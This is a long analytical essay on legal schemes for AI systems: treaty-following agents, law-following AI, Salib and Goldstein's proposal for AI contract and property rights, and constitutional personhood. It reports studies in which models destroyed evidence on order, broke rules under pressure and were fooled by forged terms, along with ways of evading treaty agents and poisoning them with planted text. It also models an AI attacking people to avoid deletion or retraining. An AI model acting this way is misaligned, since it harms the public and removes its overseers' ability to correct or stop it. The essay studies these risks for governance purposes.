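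Governments now keep treaties partly because their own staff object to breaking them. An official may refuse an order, leak it to the press or fear prosecution. An agent loyal only to its government has none of these restraints, and might even break a treaty without being told to because doing so would help its government. Other states couldn't tell whether anyone had ordered the breach. Maas and Olasunkanmi argue that even an honest government would then struggle to convince others that it was keeping its word.

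### The domestic version

The idea comes from a proposal for domestic law by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, *Law-Following AI* (2025). They call an agent that is loyal but ignores the law an "AI henchman", and they worry most about henchmen in government. In one of their examples, a prison warden forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden under American civil rights law. If the warden were an AI agent, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the agent is not a "person" under that law and the state may be immune.

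They would therefore bar agents from sensitive government work until tests showed that they reliably obeyed core parts of constitutional and criminal law. A treaty-following agent has a simpler task than a law-following one in that it applies one text rather than a large body of law. But courts can settle what the law means, while a treaty often has no court to do this, and a rival government also needs to be satisfied that the agent works.

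### Which text the agent follows

Maas and Olasunkanmi focus on new treaties that states would write with AI agents in mind. The parties would keep the official text in a secure register that every agent could consult. Because agents can read very long documents, negotiators could include separate rules for individual data centres or military bases. But longer texts are harder to negotiate and may contain contradictions.

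Before acting, an agent would check whether the order or its own plan raised a treaty question, find the relevant provision and compare plausible readings. It would then estimate the risk of a breach and refuse if the risk exceeded a level the parties had set. Running the full check for every action would take too much computing power, so agents could reuse earlier decisions on similar questions.

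The Vienna Convention's rules are the default for interpreting disputed terms. An interpreter reads the words in good faith, according to their ordinary meaning and the treaty's purpose, and considers the parties' later agreements and practice. If the meaning is still unclear, the interpreter can consult the negotiating records. Alternatively, the parties could write their own definitions and create a tribunal whose rulings the agents would follow. The tribunal could also rule on hypothetical cases in advance.

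When the parties amend the treaty, they could retrain the agents or update the register. Updating the register seems better because the model would stay the same and inspectors wouldn't have to certify it again. If only some states accepted an amendment, each agent would need to identify which version bound its state.

Maas and Olasunkanmi leave open how withdrawal should work. A treaty-following agent would presumably stop refusing actions the treaty prohibits once its state had lawfully left, so this mechanism can't bind a state after withdrawal. It could prevent a secret breach during the notice period, provided that neither government could alter the register alone.

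### An order to exceed a training cap

Suppose two states agree that neither will use more than 10²⁵ FLOP in a training run without the other's consent. One of them has a government data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents, and an agent schedules its work. A ministry orders a 72-hour training run. On the assumptions in MIRI's draft agreement, each chip performs 9.9 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so the run would use:

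9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 100,000 chips × 259,200 seconds = 2.57 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is more than two and a half times the cap, so the agent refuses and offers a 28-hour run, which would stay just under it.

An official then asks for three 24-hour runs of about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP each, with the second and third each continuing to train the model from the run before. If the treaty doesn't define a training run, the agent has to decide whether this is one run or three. Under the Vienna rules, it should prefer a reading that lets the treaty achieve its purpose. A cap that anyone could avoid by saving the model and continuing in a new run would limit very little, so the agent should count the three as one run and refuse again.

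Maas and Olasunkanmi doubt, however, that states would deploy agents that always chose the most neutral reading. They expect governments to want agents that favour the national interest when choosing among legally defensible readings, and suggest that the parties might tolerate small differences. But in this case the difference would be a model trained with more than twice the permitted compute.

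The official could also give each run to a different agent. Maas and Olasunkanmi warn that each agent in a group may judge its own part lawful and attribute the breach to the others. Or the official could show the agent a forged amendment that raises the cap.

Finally, the ministry could have engineers start the run by hand. No agent could prevent that, but the ministry would need people who might refuse or tell others about it. The agent wouldn't report the order, since the proposal only requires it to refuse.

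### Why the state remains responsible

If the agent carried out the 72-hour run, the other state would want to hold the government responsible. The main rules are in the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but courts widely accept them as a statement of customary law. Under them, responsibility depends on whether the conduct counts as the state's own, and generally doesn't require proof that the state intended it.

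Maas and Olasunkanmi find three ways to attribute an agent's conduct to a state without making the agent a legal person. The agent may depend completely on the state, which supplies the computing power it runs on. It may act on the state's instructions or under its effective control. Or the state may adopt the conduct as its own.

Under the Commission's own commentary, however, conduct counts as the state's only if at least one person acted or failed to act along the way. Some scholars conclude that existing law can't treat AI agents as agents of the state. Maas and Olasunkanmi reply that the commentary doesn't require people to do everything, and that people deploy and instruct the agent. Their reading is plausible but untested, so the parties would be wise to specify in the treaty that each state is responsible for every AI system under its jurisdiction or control. That would also stop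 an agent from reasoning that the treaty binds only states and so doesn't apply to it.

Maas and Olasunkanmi reject international legal personality for agents because it would put a separate entity between a state and its breach. O'Keefe and his co-authors go a little further in domestic law, where they would make the agent a "legal actor" with duties but no rights. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds a partial precedent in Spanish entities that have duties without being full legal persons.

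Legal scholars criticised the idea at a Cambridge workshop in August 2025, according to O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues' *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026). Some feared it would draw attention away from developers. Others doubted that a court could fairly judge an agent with no right to a lawyer or an appeal. A few wanted agents to have property rights, which is a separate proposal.

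### How reliably models follow written rules

Models have become good at legal work. According to the workshop report, OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in law school exams in spring 2025, whereas GPT-3.5 earned at most a B in 2022. But in experiments that Maas and Olasunkanmi cite, the law professors Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that models could describe the correct method for identifying customary international law and then fail to use it. The models relied on material such as reports by nonprofits instead of evidence of what states do and believe the law requires.

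Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested twelve models as purchasing assistants for companies. Putting a rule in a model's standing instructions was not enough to ensure compliance. Financial incentives, managers' demands, pressure from employees and news of what competitors had got away with each caused large compliance failures. Stating the penalty could increase violations, because a model might weigh the fine against the gain and choose to break the rule. Listing sanctions in a treaty could backfire if agents treated them the same way.

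*I must delete the evidence* (2026) describes a test in which a chief executive ordered an AI agent to destroy evidence of crimes, repeated ten times for each model. Amazon's Nova 2 and Z.ai's GLM 4.7 complied every time, DeepSeek v3.2 complied nine times, and Grok 4 complied five times. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 always refused. These large differences suggest that training strongly affects whether a model obeys such orders, which is good news for the proposal. However, ten refusals are not much of a guarantee, because a model that complied a quarter of the time would still have about a 6% chance of refusing all ten times.

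Agents may also break rules without being ordered to. ODCV-Bench, a 2025 test with 40 workplace scenarios, compared how models behaved when explicitly instructed to achieve a result and when given only a performance target. Some behaved worse with only the target and devised unethical strategies themselves, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026).

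A forged treaty amendment is also a realistic threat. *ScrapeBench* (2026) tested whether agents that collect data from websites respect the sites' terms of service. Agents did not reliably comply even when they could look up the terms. They relied heavily on the version the user pasted into the prompt and failed to check it against the live site, so a user could mislead them with false terms.

None of these tests involved an agent trained to follow a particular treaty, and several of the models were old by late 2026. But obeying a treaty requires much higher reliability than most office work, because an official can keep rephrasing a forbidden order. If an agent refused such an order 99% of the time, and each attempt were independent, an official who tried 69 times would have an even chance of getting it obeyed at least once. Models can also behave better when they recognise a test, so good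 results may not carry over to real use. Maas and Olasunkanmi accept that the agents of 2025 were too unreliable, and intended their proposal for more capable successors.

### Swapping the agent for another

The other state has to know that the certified agent follows the treaty and that the government is using it. Both states could test a model together before approving it. Inspectors could then check that nobody had altered it, and a certified server could compare a random sample of the agent's legal judgments with those of an independent agent. Inspectors would learn which model the government was running without necessarily seeing what the model was working on. This is the proposal's main advantage, since governments often reject inspections that might expose secrets.

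A government could run the certified model where inspectors look and an unrestricted one elsewhere. Maas and Olasunkanmi reply that large data centres are hard to hide, because other states can track chips, study electricity use and spy. That is convincing for the training cap, which a government could break quickly only with a large data centre, but less so for a ban on cyberattacks, because running an agent takes far less hardware than training one.

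O'Keefe and colleagues suggest chips that would run only certified agents. This would make it harder to replace treaty-following agents with uncertified ones if every major chip maker took part, including Huawei. Treaty-following agents would still need chip tracking and inspections alongside them.

### Who controls the interpretation

A government that couldn't replace the agent might try to change how it interprets the treaty. Whoever trains the model can influence its judgments, and others can try to do so by publishing large amounts of misleading text. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite the Pravda network, a group of websites and accounts that published up to 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day, apparently to influence AI models. Later tests found that leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least 33% of the time. Since the Vienna rules take account of how states apply a treaty, someone could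 also plant false records of that practice to sway the agent.

Maas and Olasunkanmi would let agents consult only authenticated records and rely on a tribunal for hard questions. A tribunal could drift from what the parties intended, but they point out that states already accept this risk with bodies such as the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea.

The domestic proposal has a similar problem, because a single judge's ruling could change the behaviour of every law-following agent at once. O'Keefe and his co-authors suggest that panels of randomly chosen judges hear such cases first. They leave open whether Congress could require the government's AI agents to reject a president's interpretation of the law, which normally binds the executive branch. That question is crucial for a treaty, because if agents had to accept the president's reading, the president could escape the cap by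 announcing that three linked runs were separate.

### Refusal and human oversight

The proposal calls for agents that refuse orders, but not ones that resist being stopped, so their refusals need not weaken human oversight. Maas and Olasunkanmi argue that a state effectively controls its agents partly because it can halt them at any moment. Unlike the AI systems given final authority under Plan A, these agents couldn't stop officials from acting by other means.

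Mistaken refusals could still be dangerous. In the workshop report's example, an autonomous weapon wrongly refuses to attack a lawful target and endangers the soldiers relying on it. Maas and Olasunkanmi would let the parties adjust how strictly agents apply the treaty, which might reduce such errors but couldn't eliminate them. Officials might therefore want an emergency override. The other government would have little reason to trust the agent if one could use the override alone, but requiring both to agree would let a rival block it in a crisis.

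Correcting an agent can be as difficult as overriding it, because correction may require retraining. If officials can retrain the agent freely, they can remove its commitment to the treaty. If the parties lock the certified model, neither government can fix a fault without the other's approval.

The problem is worse when the agent helps to build its successor. Maas and Olasunkanmi consider requiring agents that do AI research to make later models follow the treaty too. They warn that this might mean giving the agents network access and authority that most states would refuse to grant and a misaligned agent could abuse. Joint approval of each new model would be slower, but it would leave the decision with people.

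## The proposal to give AI systems contract and property rights

A treaty-following agent has duties but no rights, and the scheme works only if training has made the agent willing to obey. Salib and Goldstein (2026) start from the case in which that training has failed. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, published in the Virginia Law Review, they argue that capable AI systems with their own goals should be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, because this would make people safer. Peter Salib teaches law at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein teaches philosophy at the University of Hong Kong. Their argument doesn't depend on whether an AI system can suffer, which is the usual starting point for AI rights.

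### The game without rights

Salib and Goldstein treat the game's two players, people and AI systems, as single actors, much as theorists of war treat states. The AI must have goals that partly conflict with people's and be able to anticipate what others will do. It must also be powerful enough that people can't reliably control it, but not so powerful that it can be sure of defeating them. Salib and Goldstein use "goal" to mean only an outcome that the system's actions tend to bring about.

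Under current law, an AI system is its developer's property. The developer may delete or retrain it, and the police and courts would side with the developer. Salib and Goldstein expect companies to use this power, because a model whose goals overlap with the company's by 40% is worth much less to it than a replacement with an overlap of 80%. The company benefits from the replacement, but everyone else bears most of the risk, because an AI that resisted might attack anyone likely to help the company.

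Each player can attack the other or ignore it. Attacks by people include shutting the AI down, retraining it and taking total control of it. An attack by the AI is anything that stops people from pursuing their own goals. An attacker has reason to permanently disable the other player, since an opponent who recovers could retaliate. The table gives the AI's payoff first and people's second.

| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
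|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI ignores people | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If people hold back, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back too. The AI does better by attacking in either case, and the same is true for people. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. Promises don't help, because each side would gain by breaking its promise and knows that the other would too. Legal penalties don't help either, because an AI that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose.

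The model depends on the order of the payoffs, not their exact values. That order follows from assuming that an attacker can win resources, that attacks destroy some of what they win, that attacking is better than being attacked, and that mutual attack destroys the most. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might fit, including some in which peace is easier to reach, but they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. That makes it a good test of a remedy, but it is not evidence that people and AI systems will face these payoffs. *From Conflict to Coexistence*, a forum post about the model, found almost no other formal analysis of conflict between people and AGI.

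### Why a right not to be deleted is not enough

The rights that people usually propose for AI systems resemble animal welfare laws. They would stop an owner from needlessly deleting a system or changing its goals, but the owner could still make it work all day. Salib and Goldstein model these protections as a legal penalty that applies when people exploit an AI that obeys. The penalty raises the AI's payoff from 0 to 1,500 and lowers people's payoff from 5,000 to 3,500.

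The AI then obeys, because 1,500 is better than the 1,000 it would get from a war. People exploit it, because 3,500 is better than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. This keeps the peace, but people are safe only as long as they exploit the AI. If they left it alone, it could gain 5,000 by attacking.

The peace is also fragile. The AI needs more than 1,000 to obey, and people need to keep more than 3,000 to prefer exploitation, so these rights can work only if a one-sided attack by people is worth more than 4,000 to begin with. The AI would also have little reason to trust these rights, because people lose something with every improvement in its treatment and could later repeal it. Salib and Goldstein add that such rights would be hard to pass, given how little voters have done for farm animals.

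### How small trades change the payoffs

A contract between humans and AIs not to attack each other would be worthless, because the winner of a war would leave no court to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein rely on ordinary trade instead. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. At present the customer could refuse to provide the computing time, and the AI's owner could take any that the customer did provide.

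In the proposal's model of a single sale, each side gets 1 if there is no deal and 3 if both keep their word, because the buyer values the goods more than the seller does. A buyer who takes the goods without paying gets 5 and leaves the seller with nothing, and a seller who takes the money without delivering does the same to the buyer. Without a court, both would cheat, so they don't trade. If a court makes the cheat pay damages, either side would get only 2 by cheating, so both do better by keeping their word.

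Each side gains only 3 from a sale, compared with the 5,000 an attack could bring, but trade can continue, whereas an attack ends the game. After 1,667 sales, each side has earned 5,001, more than any attack would bring.

| | People attack | People trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI trades | 0, 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Attacking a peaceful partner no longer pays, but attacking one who is about to attack still does. Peace and war are both stable, and each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. The table shows how much trust peace requires. If trade is worth V and the other side will trade with probability q, trading is the better choice when

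V × q > 5,000 × q + 1,000 × (1 − q), or q > 1,000 ÷ (V − 4,000).

When trade is worth 5,001, each side must be 99.9% sure that the other will trade. At 6,000 it must be more than 50% sure, and at 10,000 just over 17% sure. Salib and Goldstein think the gains from trade would eventually be enormous, so little trust would be needed. They also think legal rights can create trust, because a government that grants them shows that it intends to trade.

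The model's conclusion is less secure if trade might stop. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which gives later gains less weight, and say that including it would generally just mean more rounds. That is true only if the discount is small. Suppose there is a fixed chance, p, that each sale is the last. The expected number of sales is 1 ÷ p and the expected gain is 3 ÷ p, which exceeds 5,000 only if p is below 0.06%. With one sale a day, that limit is roughly a 20% chance each year that trade ends. An AI that expected a higher chance than that would do better to attack at once, however long trade could last. Larger gains from each sale would raise this limit.

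The model also fixes an attacker's total payoff at 5,000 no matter when it attacks, as though attacking erased everything it had already earned from trade. A real attacker might keep those earnings. It would then compare the 5,000 only with the trade still to come, so past cooperation would not deter an attack unless future trade looked just as profitable.

Salib and Goldstein support the model with evidence about people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and in a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings make it plausible that trade reduces hostility, but the people studied could not copy themselves or do every job their trading partners did, and an AI might be able to do both.

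### What the package includes and leaves out

Contracts would be useless to an AI that could not keep its earnings, so it would need a right to own property. It would also need to be able to sue over deliberate damage, because otherwise people could threaten to destroy it unless it accepted their terms. Salib and Goldstein compare such threats to the Portuguese Inquisition, which targeted wealthy Jewish merchants to extort money from them. An AI would also need a fair hearing when it sued.

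The proposal takes no firm position on whether AI systems should vote. Foreign companies and immigrants without citizenship can make enforceable contracts although they cannot vote, and governments rarely tax them so heavily that the contracts become pointless. The proposal opposes three other rights for AI systems. A right to self-improvement could suddenly upset the balance of power, a right to reproduce could let AI systems outnumber people, and a right to privacy could let them hide dangerous new abilities.

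An AI with these rights would still be regulated. Salib and Goldstein argue that the rights make regulation possible, because an AI with money and contracts has something to lose. It might have to accept human oversight of any improvement to its abilities, stay out of politics and weapons, log how it used its computing power and share copies of its trained model with regulators. They would base fines on how much a breach helped the AI escape control, because a dangerous step may do no immediate harm.

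The proposal would give AI systems ordinary legal rights like those of companies, without constitutional protection, so governments could withdraw them. Some critics, including the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, fear that AI rights would stop people from switching off a dangerous system. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, respond that rights like a company's would not cause this problem, because a state can dissolve the companies it creates.

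But a power to dissolve the AI at will gives it a reason to attack first again. Alexander and Simon suspect that when survival is at stake, only rights that no state can revoke may reliably produce cooperation. A law could partly address this by letting officials suspend an AI but not delete it. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) argues that people can take an AI system offline temporarily without doing it permanent harm. In the game, a suspended AI could still expect to trade again.

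### When people have nothing left to sell

Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal fails if people have nothing to offer AIs. An AI could buy land, chips and power stations from people, but only until it owned what it wanted, so lasting peace depends on human work remaining valuable.

They expect AI eventually to do every job more efficiently than people, but argue that trade could continue. In their example, Alice is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, takes an hour and charges $300. Alice hires Betty because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost earnings. Similarly, an AI that wanted to find prime numbers might pay people to maintain its servers, because any chips it used to steer a repair robot could not be used to search for primes.

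The proposal works only if the AI is short of something that people don't need. People can live without AI chips, so an AI short of chips has reason to hire people. But people need energy to live, and Salib and Goldstein write that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) raises the same danger for land and minerals, and warns that a capable enough AI might ignore human property rights. Salib and Goldstein reply that a more powerful AI could remove the shortage, for example by building fusion reactors.

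An AI will never pay a person more than the value of the chip time that the person's work saves, just as Alice will never pay Betty more than $500. If a build-up of chips like Plan A's made chip time much cheaper, wages could fall below the cost of food even though both sides still gained from every trade. Salib and Goldstein claim only that great prosperity is possible. Smaller gains from trade would also weaken the incentive to keep the peace, because at 0.3 a sale the players would need 16,667 sales to match the gain from an attack.

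### When the AI grows stronger

Salib and Goldstein describe a possible war between people and an AI that would destroy 20% of all resources, with each side equally likely to win. Each side can expect 40% of the original resources from fighting, so any division that gives both more than 40% is better than war. If the AI's chance of winning rose to 90%, it could expect 72% from a war and people only 8%. Peace would still be possible, but people would have to accept a share between 8% and 28%.

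If people foresaw this, they might prefer to fight while the odds were even. Salib and Goldstein reply that trade increases total resources. In this example, 28% of the later total would be worth more than 40% of today's if resources had grown by more than 43%. If people could keep only 8%, resources would have to grow to more than five times today's level. Peace therefore depends on wealth growing fast enough to make up for people's weakening position.

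They concede that rights could make things worse if a moderately powerful AI used its earnings to become so powerful that it no longer needed or feared people. They would use the legal duties to slow this down and would also try to deter an attack. Even an unreliable off switch would make war riskier for the AI, as would a system that could cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, which would hurt an AI far more than it would hurt people.

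Salib and Goldstein conclude that if rights make any difference, they are much more likely to reduce the danger than to increase it, because war is almost certain without them. This conclusion depends on the first game being an accurate model of the situation. If developers could keep a moderately powerful AI under control by other means, or if a treaty stopped them from building it, giving it money would add a new danger. Salib and Goldstein think a ban on such systems might be wise if it were feasible, but doubt that governments could carry one out.

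*Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) warns that superintelligent systems allowed to build up wealth would become economic actors whose interests may not match people's, and that they could come to own most of the economy without breaking any law. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes companies run by AI but owned by people, answers that the profits of automation will go to somebody anyway. Human owners would also have little reason to let an AI spend company money on its own goals, though they might pay a salary to one that performed well.

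*Against Coercion* (2026) would go further than Salib and Goldstein by giving AI systems a permanent right to own their trained models and the compute they need to exist. One objection is that a superintelligence might accept this bargain while weak and break it later. The paper replies that the AI would also need the legal order for protection against other AI systems. That gives a superintelligence a good reason to keep the bargain only while it has strong rivals. A permanent right to compute would also stop a government from confiscating chips under a treaty like MIRI's.

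### When copies multiply

Unlike a person, an AI can be copied thousands of times within hours, and Salib and Goldstein leave open how the law should count AI systems. They suggest that copies that have identical goals and can coordinate would act as one decision-maker, so their game has a single AI player.

If one of the 700 agents in the Hugging Face incident had signed a contract and broken it, a court would have had to decide whether the other 699 were also liable. Treating each copy as a separate legal person would let a model put its savings in one copy and its debts in another, while treating all the copies as one person would let one faulty copy bankrupt the rest.

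Salib and Goldstein accept that private-law rights might no longer give AI systems a reason to cooperate if the systems could multiply without oversight and coordinate easily, so their proposal denies AI systems a right to reproduce. But an AI that can earn money and rent compute already has most of what it needs to run more copies of itself. To enforce the limit, regulators would need to know who was using which chips, and export officials have struggled to find that out.

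### When a state does not enforce the contracts

Salib and Goldstein assume that judges, police and soldiers follow the law by default. They therefore think legal change matters, since a judge is unlikely to enforce an AI's contract if the AI is property under the statute. They reject the view, common among scholars who think international law has little effect on states, that law merely follows the balance of power. Their argument is strong within one country, but it doesn't explain why other countries would adopt the same law.

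Suppose one country enforces AI contracts and another lets owners seize whatever their systems earn. An AI in the second country has the same reason to attack as in the original game, and its attack might spread to the first country. Systems and customers who could choose would prefer the first country, since each side gains more where courts punish cheating. But companies in the second country would get AI labour without paying for it.

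In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), Will MacAskill suggests that paying AI systems for their work could slow a rapid acceleration of AI research and give the systems less reason to take over. But a country that did this alone would put its own companies at a disadvantage. He thinks an effective rule would probably need international agreement, and that checking compliance would be very difficult. Inspectors would find it much harder to show that a government honours its contracts with AI systems than to count the chips those systems run on.

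### Settling the rights before they settle themselves

MacAskill expects governments to make some decisions about AI rights soon, whether or not they have thought them through. Companies already have legal rights, so as AI agents do more business there may be commercial reasons to give agents similar ones. It is just as possible that governments will deny AI systems rights by default, because people who profit from owning them won't want to give them up. MacAskill expects most future beings to be digital, so a careless early rule could affect far more lives than governments expected when they made it.

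What AI systems say about their status may be unreliable. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect customers to want assistants and companions that act as though they have feelings, whether or not they do. They also expect developers to train systems to play down questions about their status, for instance by saying that they like to serve. An AI's request for rights, or its lack of interest in them, would then mainly reflect what its developer wanted to sell.

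MacAskill argues that public discussion has focused on consciousness and welfare, and that economic and political rights also need attention. These two kinds of rights have very different consequences. He notes that if digital beings could vote, they would soon hold almost all the votes.

Salib and Goldstein, both visiting scholars at Forethought, which published MacAskill's essay, also want lawmakers to act early. They would grant AI systems private-law rights as soon as the systems could use them to their own benefit, and before the systems became dangerous. Systems in early 2026 were not always ready. Salib and Goldstein cite a customer who talked a company's chatbot into an 80% discount on an £8,000 order, and note that the law lets children cancel contracts for similar reasons. They argue that once systems are competent enough, people give something up by granting rights early, and so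 show that they mean to cooperate.

They see little danger in acting too soon. They expect people would unite against an AI that did something terrifying, and don't think its rights would stand in the way. But if people could set those rights aside after a scare, the promise of them is weak, and the model depends on the AI believing it. MacAskill is more cautious and warns that granting too many rights too early could make it easier to lose control of AI systems.

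He proposes that laws on AI rights should expire unless legislators renew them. He cites as a precedent Intelsat, which built the first global satellite communications network. Its founders began with interim agreements, opened talks on permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

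An expiry date on these rights is sensible when nobody knows the right answer, but it conflicts with the Salib-Goldstein model, in which peace holds only if the players don't know which round will be the last. An AI that expected to lose its property in 2040 would have less to lose by attacking in 2039. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by reviewing only the rights of new systems and guaranteeing what existing ones owned. That guarantee would be very hard to withdraw if the first grant of rights proved to be a mistake.

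## Could the US Constitution protect AI systems?

A constitutional right for AI systems would be harder to undo than the contract and property rights that Salib and Goldstein propose, which Congress could repeal. Removing it would require either the courts to reverse themselves or a constitutional amendment, which in practice needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and the approval of 38 states. No American court has recognised such a right for an AI system, though lawyers have debated the possibility for more than thirty years.

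### Solum's two test cases

In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, Solum (1992) imagined two claims reaching a court. In one, somebody wants to appoint an AI system as a trustee to manage property for another person's benefit. In the other, an AI system claims that nobody may own it because the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery.

In the trustee case, the question is whether an AI would be competent, and the court would not need to know whether it had an inner life. A trustee has to invest money, make payments and cope with surprises such as a lawsuit. One objection is that any person who stands by to make the hard decisions is the real trustee. Solum replies that an AI might run thousands of trusts and need that person for only a few, or for none. It would be odd to call someone the trustee of trusts they had never dealt with.

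It would in the slavery case, at least if the right is meant to protect the AI for its own sake. Solum considers three objections to such a right.

The simplest objection is that only human beings can have constitutional rights. The Fourteenth Amendment grants citizenship to people "born or naturalized" in the United States, and machines are not born. But the amendment guarantees due process and equal protection to any "person", a term that courts have long applied to companies. Some people believe that being human is the most basic reason for protecting someone. Solum thinks this resembles the reasoning of slave owners, but admits he has no argument that would persuade people who hold this belief. Others fear that AI systems with rights would take over, and he responds that the remedy is to avoid building such systems.

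Another objection is that AI systems lack something essential, such as a soul, consciousness, feelings or free will. Solum rules out arguments about souls because courts in a society with many religions shouldn't decide cases on contested theology. He answers the free will objection by pointing out that human actions have causes too. He would settle the remaining questions largely by experience. If people dealt with AI systems every day and it made practical sense to treat them as conscious, he thinks a jury would probably take the claim that they were conscious seriously.

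The last objection is that people own what they make. Solum answers that parents make children without owning them, and that a human being assembled in a laboratory from synthetic DNA would not be the laboratory's slave. Whether an AI system is property therefore depends on whether it is a person, so its owner can't cite ownership as proof that it isn't one.

### Three grounds for a right

The case for giving AI systems free speech rights depends on the purpose of those rights. If the purpose is to let speakers express themselves, a court must ask whether an AI has a self to express. Solum notes that the AI's inner life is irrelevant if the purpose is to give the public useful information.

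Constitutional protection for AI systems could be based on the systems' own interests, the rights of the people and companies that make and use them, or the benefit to society. A right based on an AI system's interests would belong to the system, while one based on the rights of its makers and users would belong to them, even if the system produced the words. Social benefit could justify giving a right to almost anything, including a ship, but only for as long as doing so remained beneficial.

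Kalantry (2025), in *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, applies a similar test, which she takes from the legal scholar Jessica Berg. Companies pass it because legal personality lets people pool their money and gives injured customers someone to sue. Kalantry finds that AI systems fail it because she sees no sign that they are conscious and expects that making them legal persons would leave victims suing a chatbot with no money instead of its developer. Lawmakers could require each AI to carry insurance, but she doubts that developers would provide enough. AI systems could pass her test if they develop interests of their own.

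### Companies, a river and some apes

Companies are the usual precedent for giving constitutional rights to AI systems. In 1886 the Supreme Court decided a railroad's tax case without ruling on whether the Fourteenth Amendment protected companies. According to Quartz, the court reporter, a former railroad executive, added a note that the chief justice had said the amendment did protect them. Later courts built on the note. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Court protected corporate political spending, reasoning that companies are associations of citizens.

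That reasoning doesn't apply to an AI system. Solum writes that a company may be only a placeholder for the rights of human beings, since seizing its property injures its shareholders. An AI system has no members whose rights it could stand in for. Its developer does have members, but the developer is already a legal person and can go to court in its own name.

New Zealand's Whanganui River seems a closer precedent, because a river isn't an association of people. In 2017, as part of a settlement with the Māori people of the river, Parliament gave it all the rights, duties and liabilities of a legal person, but it did this through an ordinary law, which it can repeal. Two guardians speak for the river, one chosen by the government and one by the Māori. AI systems have no such community. In *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, written for the Institute for Family Studies, Ehrett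 (2026) expects that developers would become the guardians and gain political power by speaking for "helpless" systems that exist only on their hardware.

*Tool or Colleague?*, an essay in the journal nonsite.org, traces the legal case for nature to Christopher Stone, who proposed in 1972 that trees should be able to sue. Stone wanted a legal device to help people protect what they valued. Supporters of AI personhood often argue instead that people already treat AI systems as if they had intentions, so the law should too. The essay objects that this habit is a much weaker reason than a shared purpose.

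Lawsuits on behalf of animals are an even closer comparison for a claim based on an AI's own interests, and so far they have failed. In the 2010s a New York appeals court refused to free two captive chimpanzees, Kiko and Tommy, reasoning that they could not bear legal duties. In 2022 the state's highest court ruled 5–2 against an elephant named Happy. The dissenters thought any autonomous being, whatever its species, could have the right to challenge an unjust loss of freedom.

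Babies have rights without duties, so the chimpanzee ruling's link between rights and duties needs further explanation. Ehrett quotes the law professor Richard Cupp, who argues that people have rights as members of a community in which moral responsibility is the norm. An AI system might have a stronger claim than a chimpanzee based on duties, since it can read a contract and follow it, but it would have a weaker claim based on suffering, since almost nobody doubts that chimpanzees suffer.

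### Speech

The First Amendment forbids the government to abridge "the freedom of speech" and does not specify whose speech it protects. Any free speech right in an AI system's output could therefore belong to its developer, its users or, much less plausibly, the system itself.

In the leading case, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her son Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in 2024. He had spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app that simulates fictional characters. The company argued that the First Amendment barred all her claims because its users had a right to receive the chatbots' speech.

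In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let the company rely on its users' rights, as the Supreme Court had once let a beer seller challenge a law on behalf of young male customers. But she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbots' output was speech at that stage. The company had compared its chatbots to video games, which the First Amendment protects, without showing that the chatbots' output expresses ideas in the same way. She cited a question that Justice Amy Coney Barrett had raised in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case about social media, about whether any human has made an expressive choice when a platform leaves an AI tool to decide which posts are hateful.

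Conway wrote in a footnote that the chatbot is not a "person", so the Bill of Rights does not protect it. She cited a 1983 ruling about Blackie, a talking cat who performed for money on the streets of Augusta, Georgia.

She also let Garcia's product liability claims proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design, such as its failure to check users' ages, rather than the ideas in the conversations. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, calls it baffling that a judge wanted an explanation of why words are speech. The case then settled, as Lyons (2026) notes in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, so it produced no final answer.

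Lyons thinks the First Amendment protects many chatbot outputs. *AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026) bases that protection on two rights that courts already recognise. Americans have a right to receive ideas from any source, and companies have a right to editorial control, which here covers the choice of training data and guardrails. EFF, a digital rights group, warns that without protection the government could ban chatbots that criticise it.

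On the other side, TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, told the Florida court that the output lacks human intent and expressive purpose because a statistical process generates it. Peter Salib, who supports property rights for AI systems, also argues that their output is not protected speech because nobody expresses themselves when a model generates a sentence. He worries that full protection would subject AI safety laws to the strictest constitutional review, since those laws must limit what models can "say".

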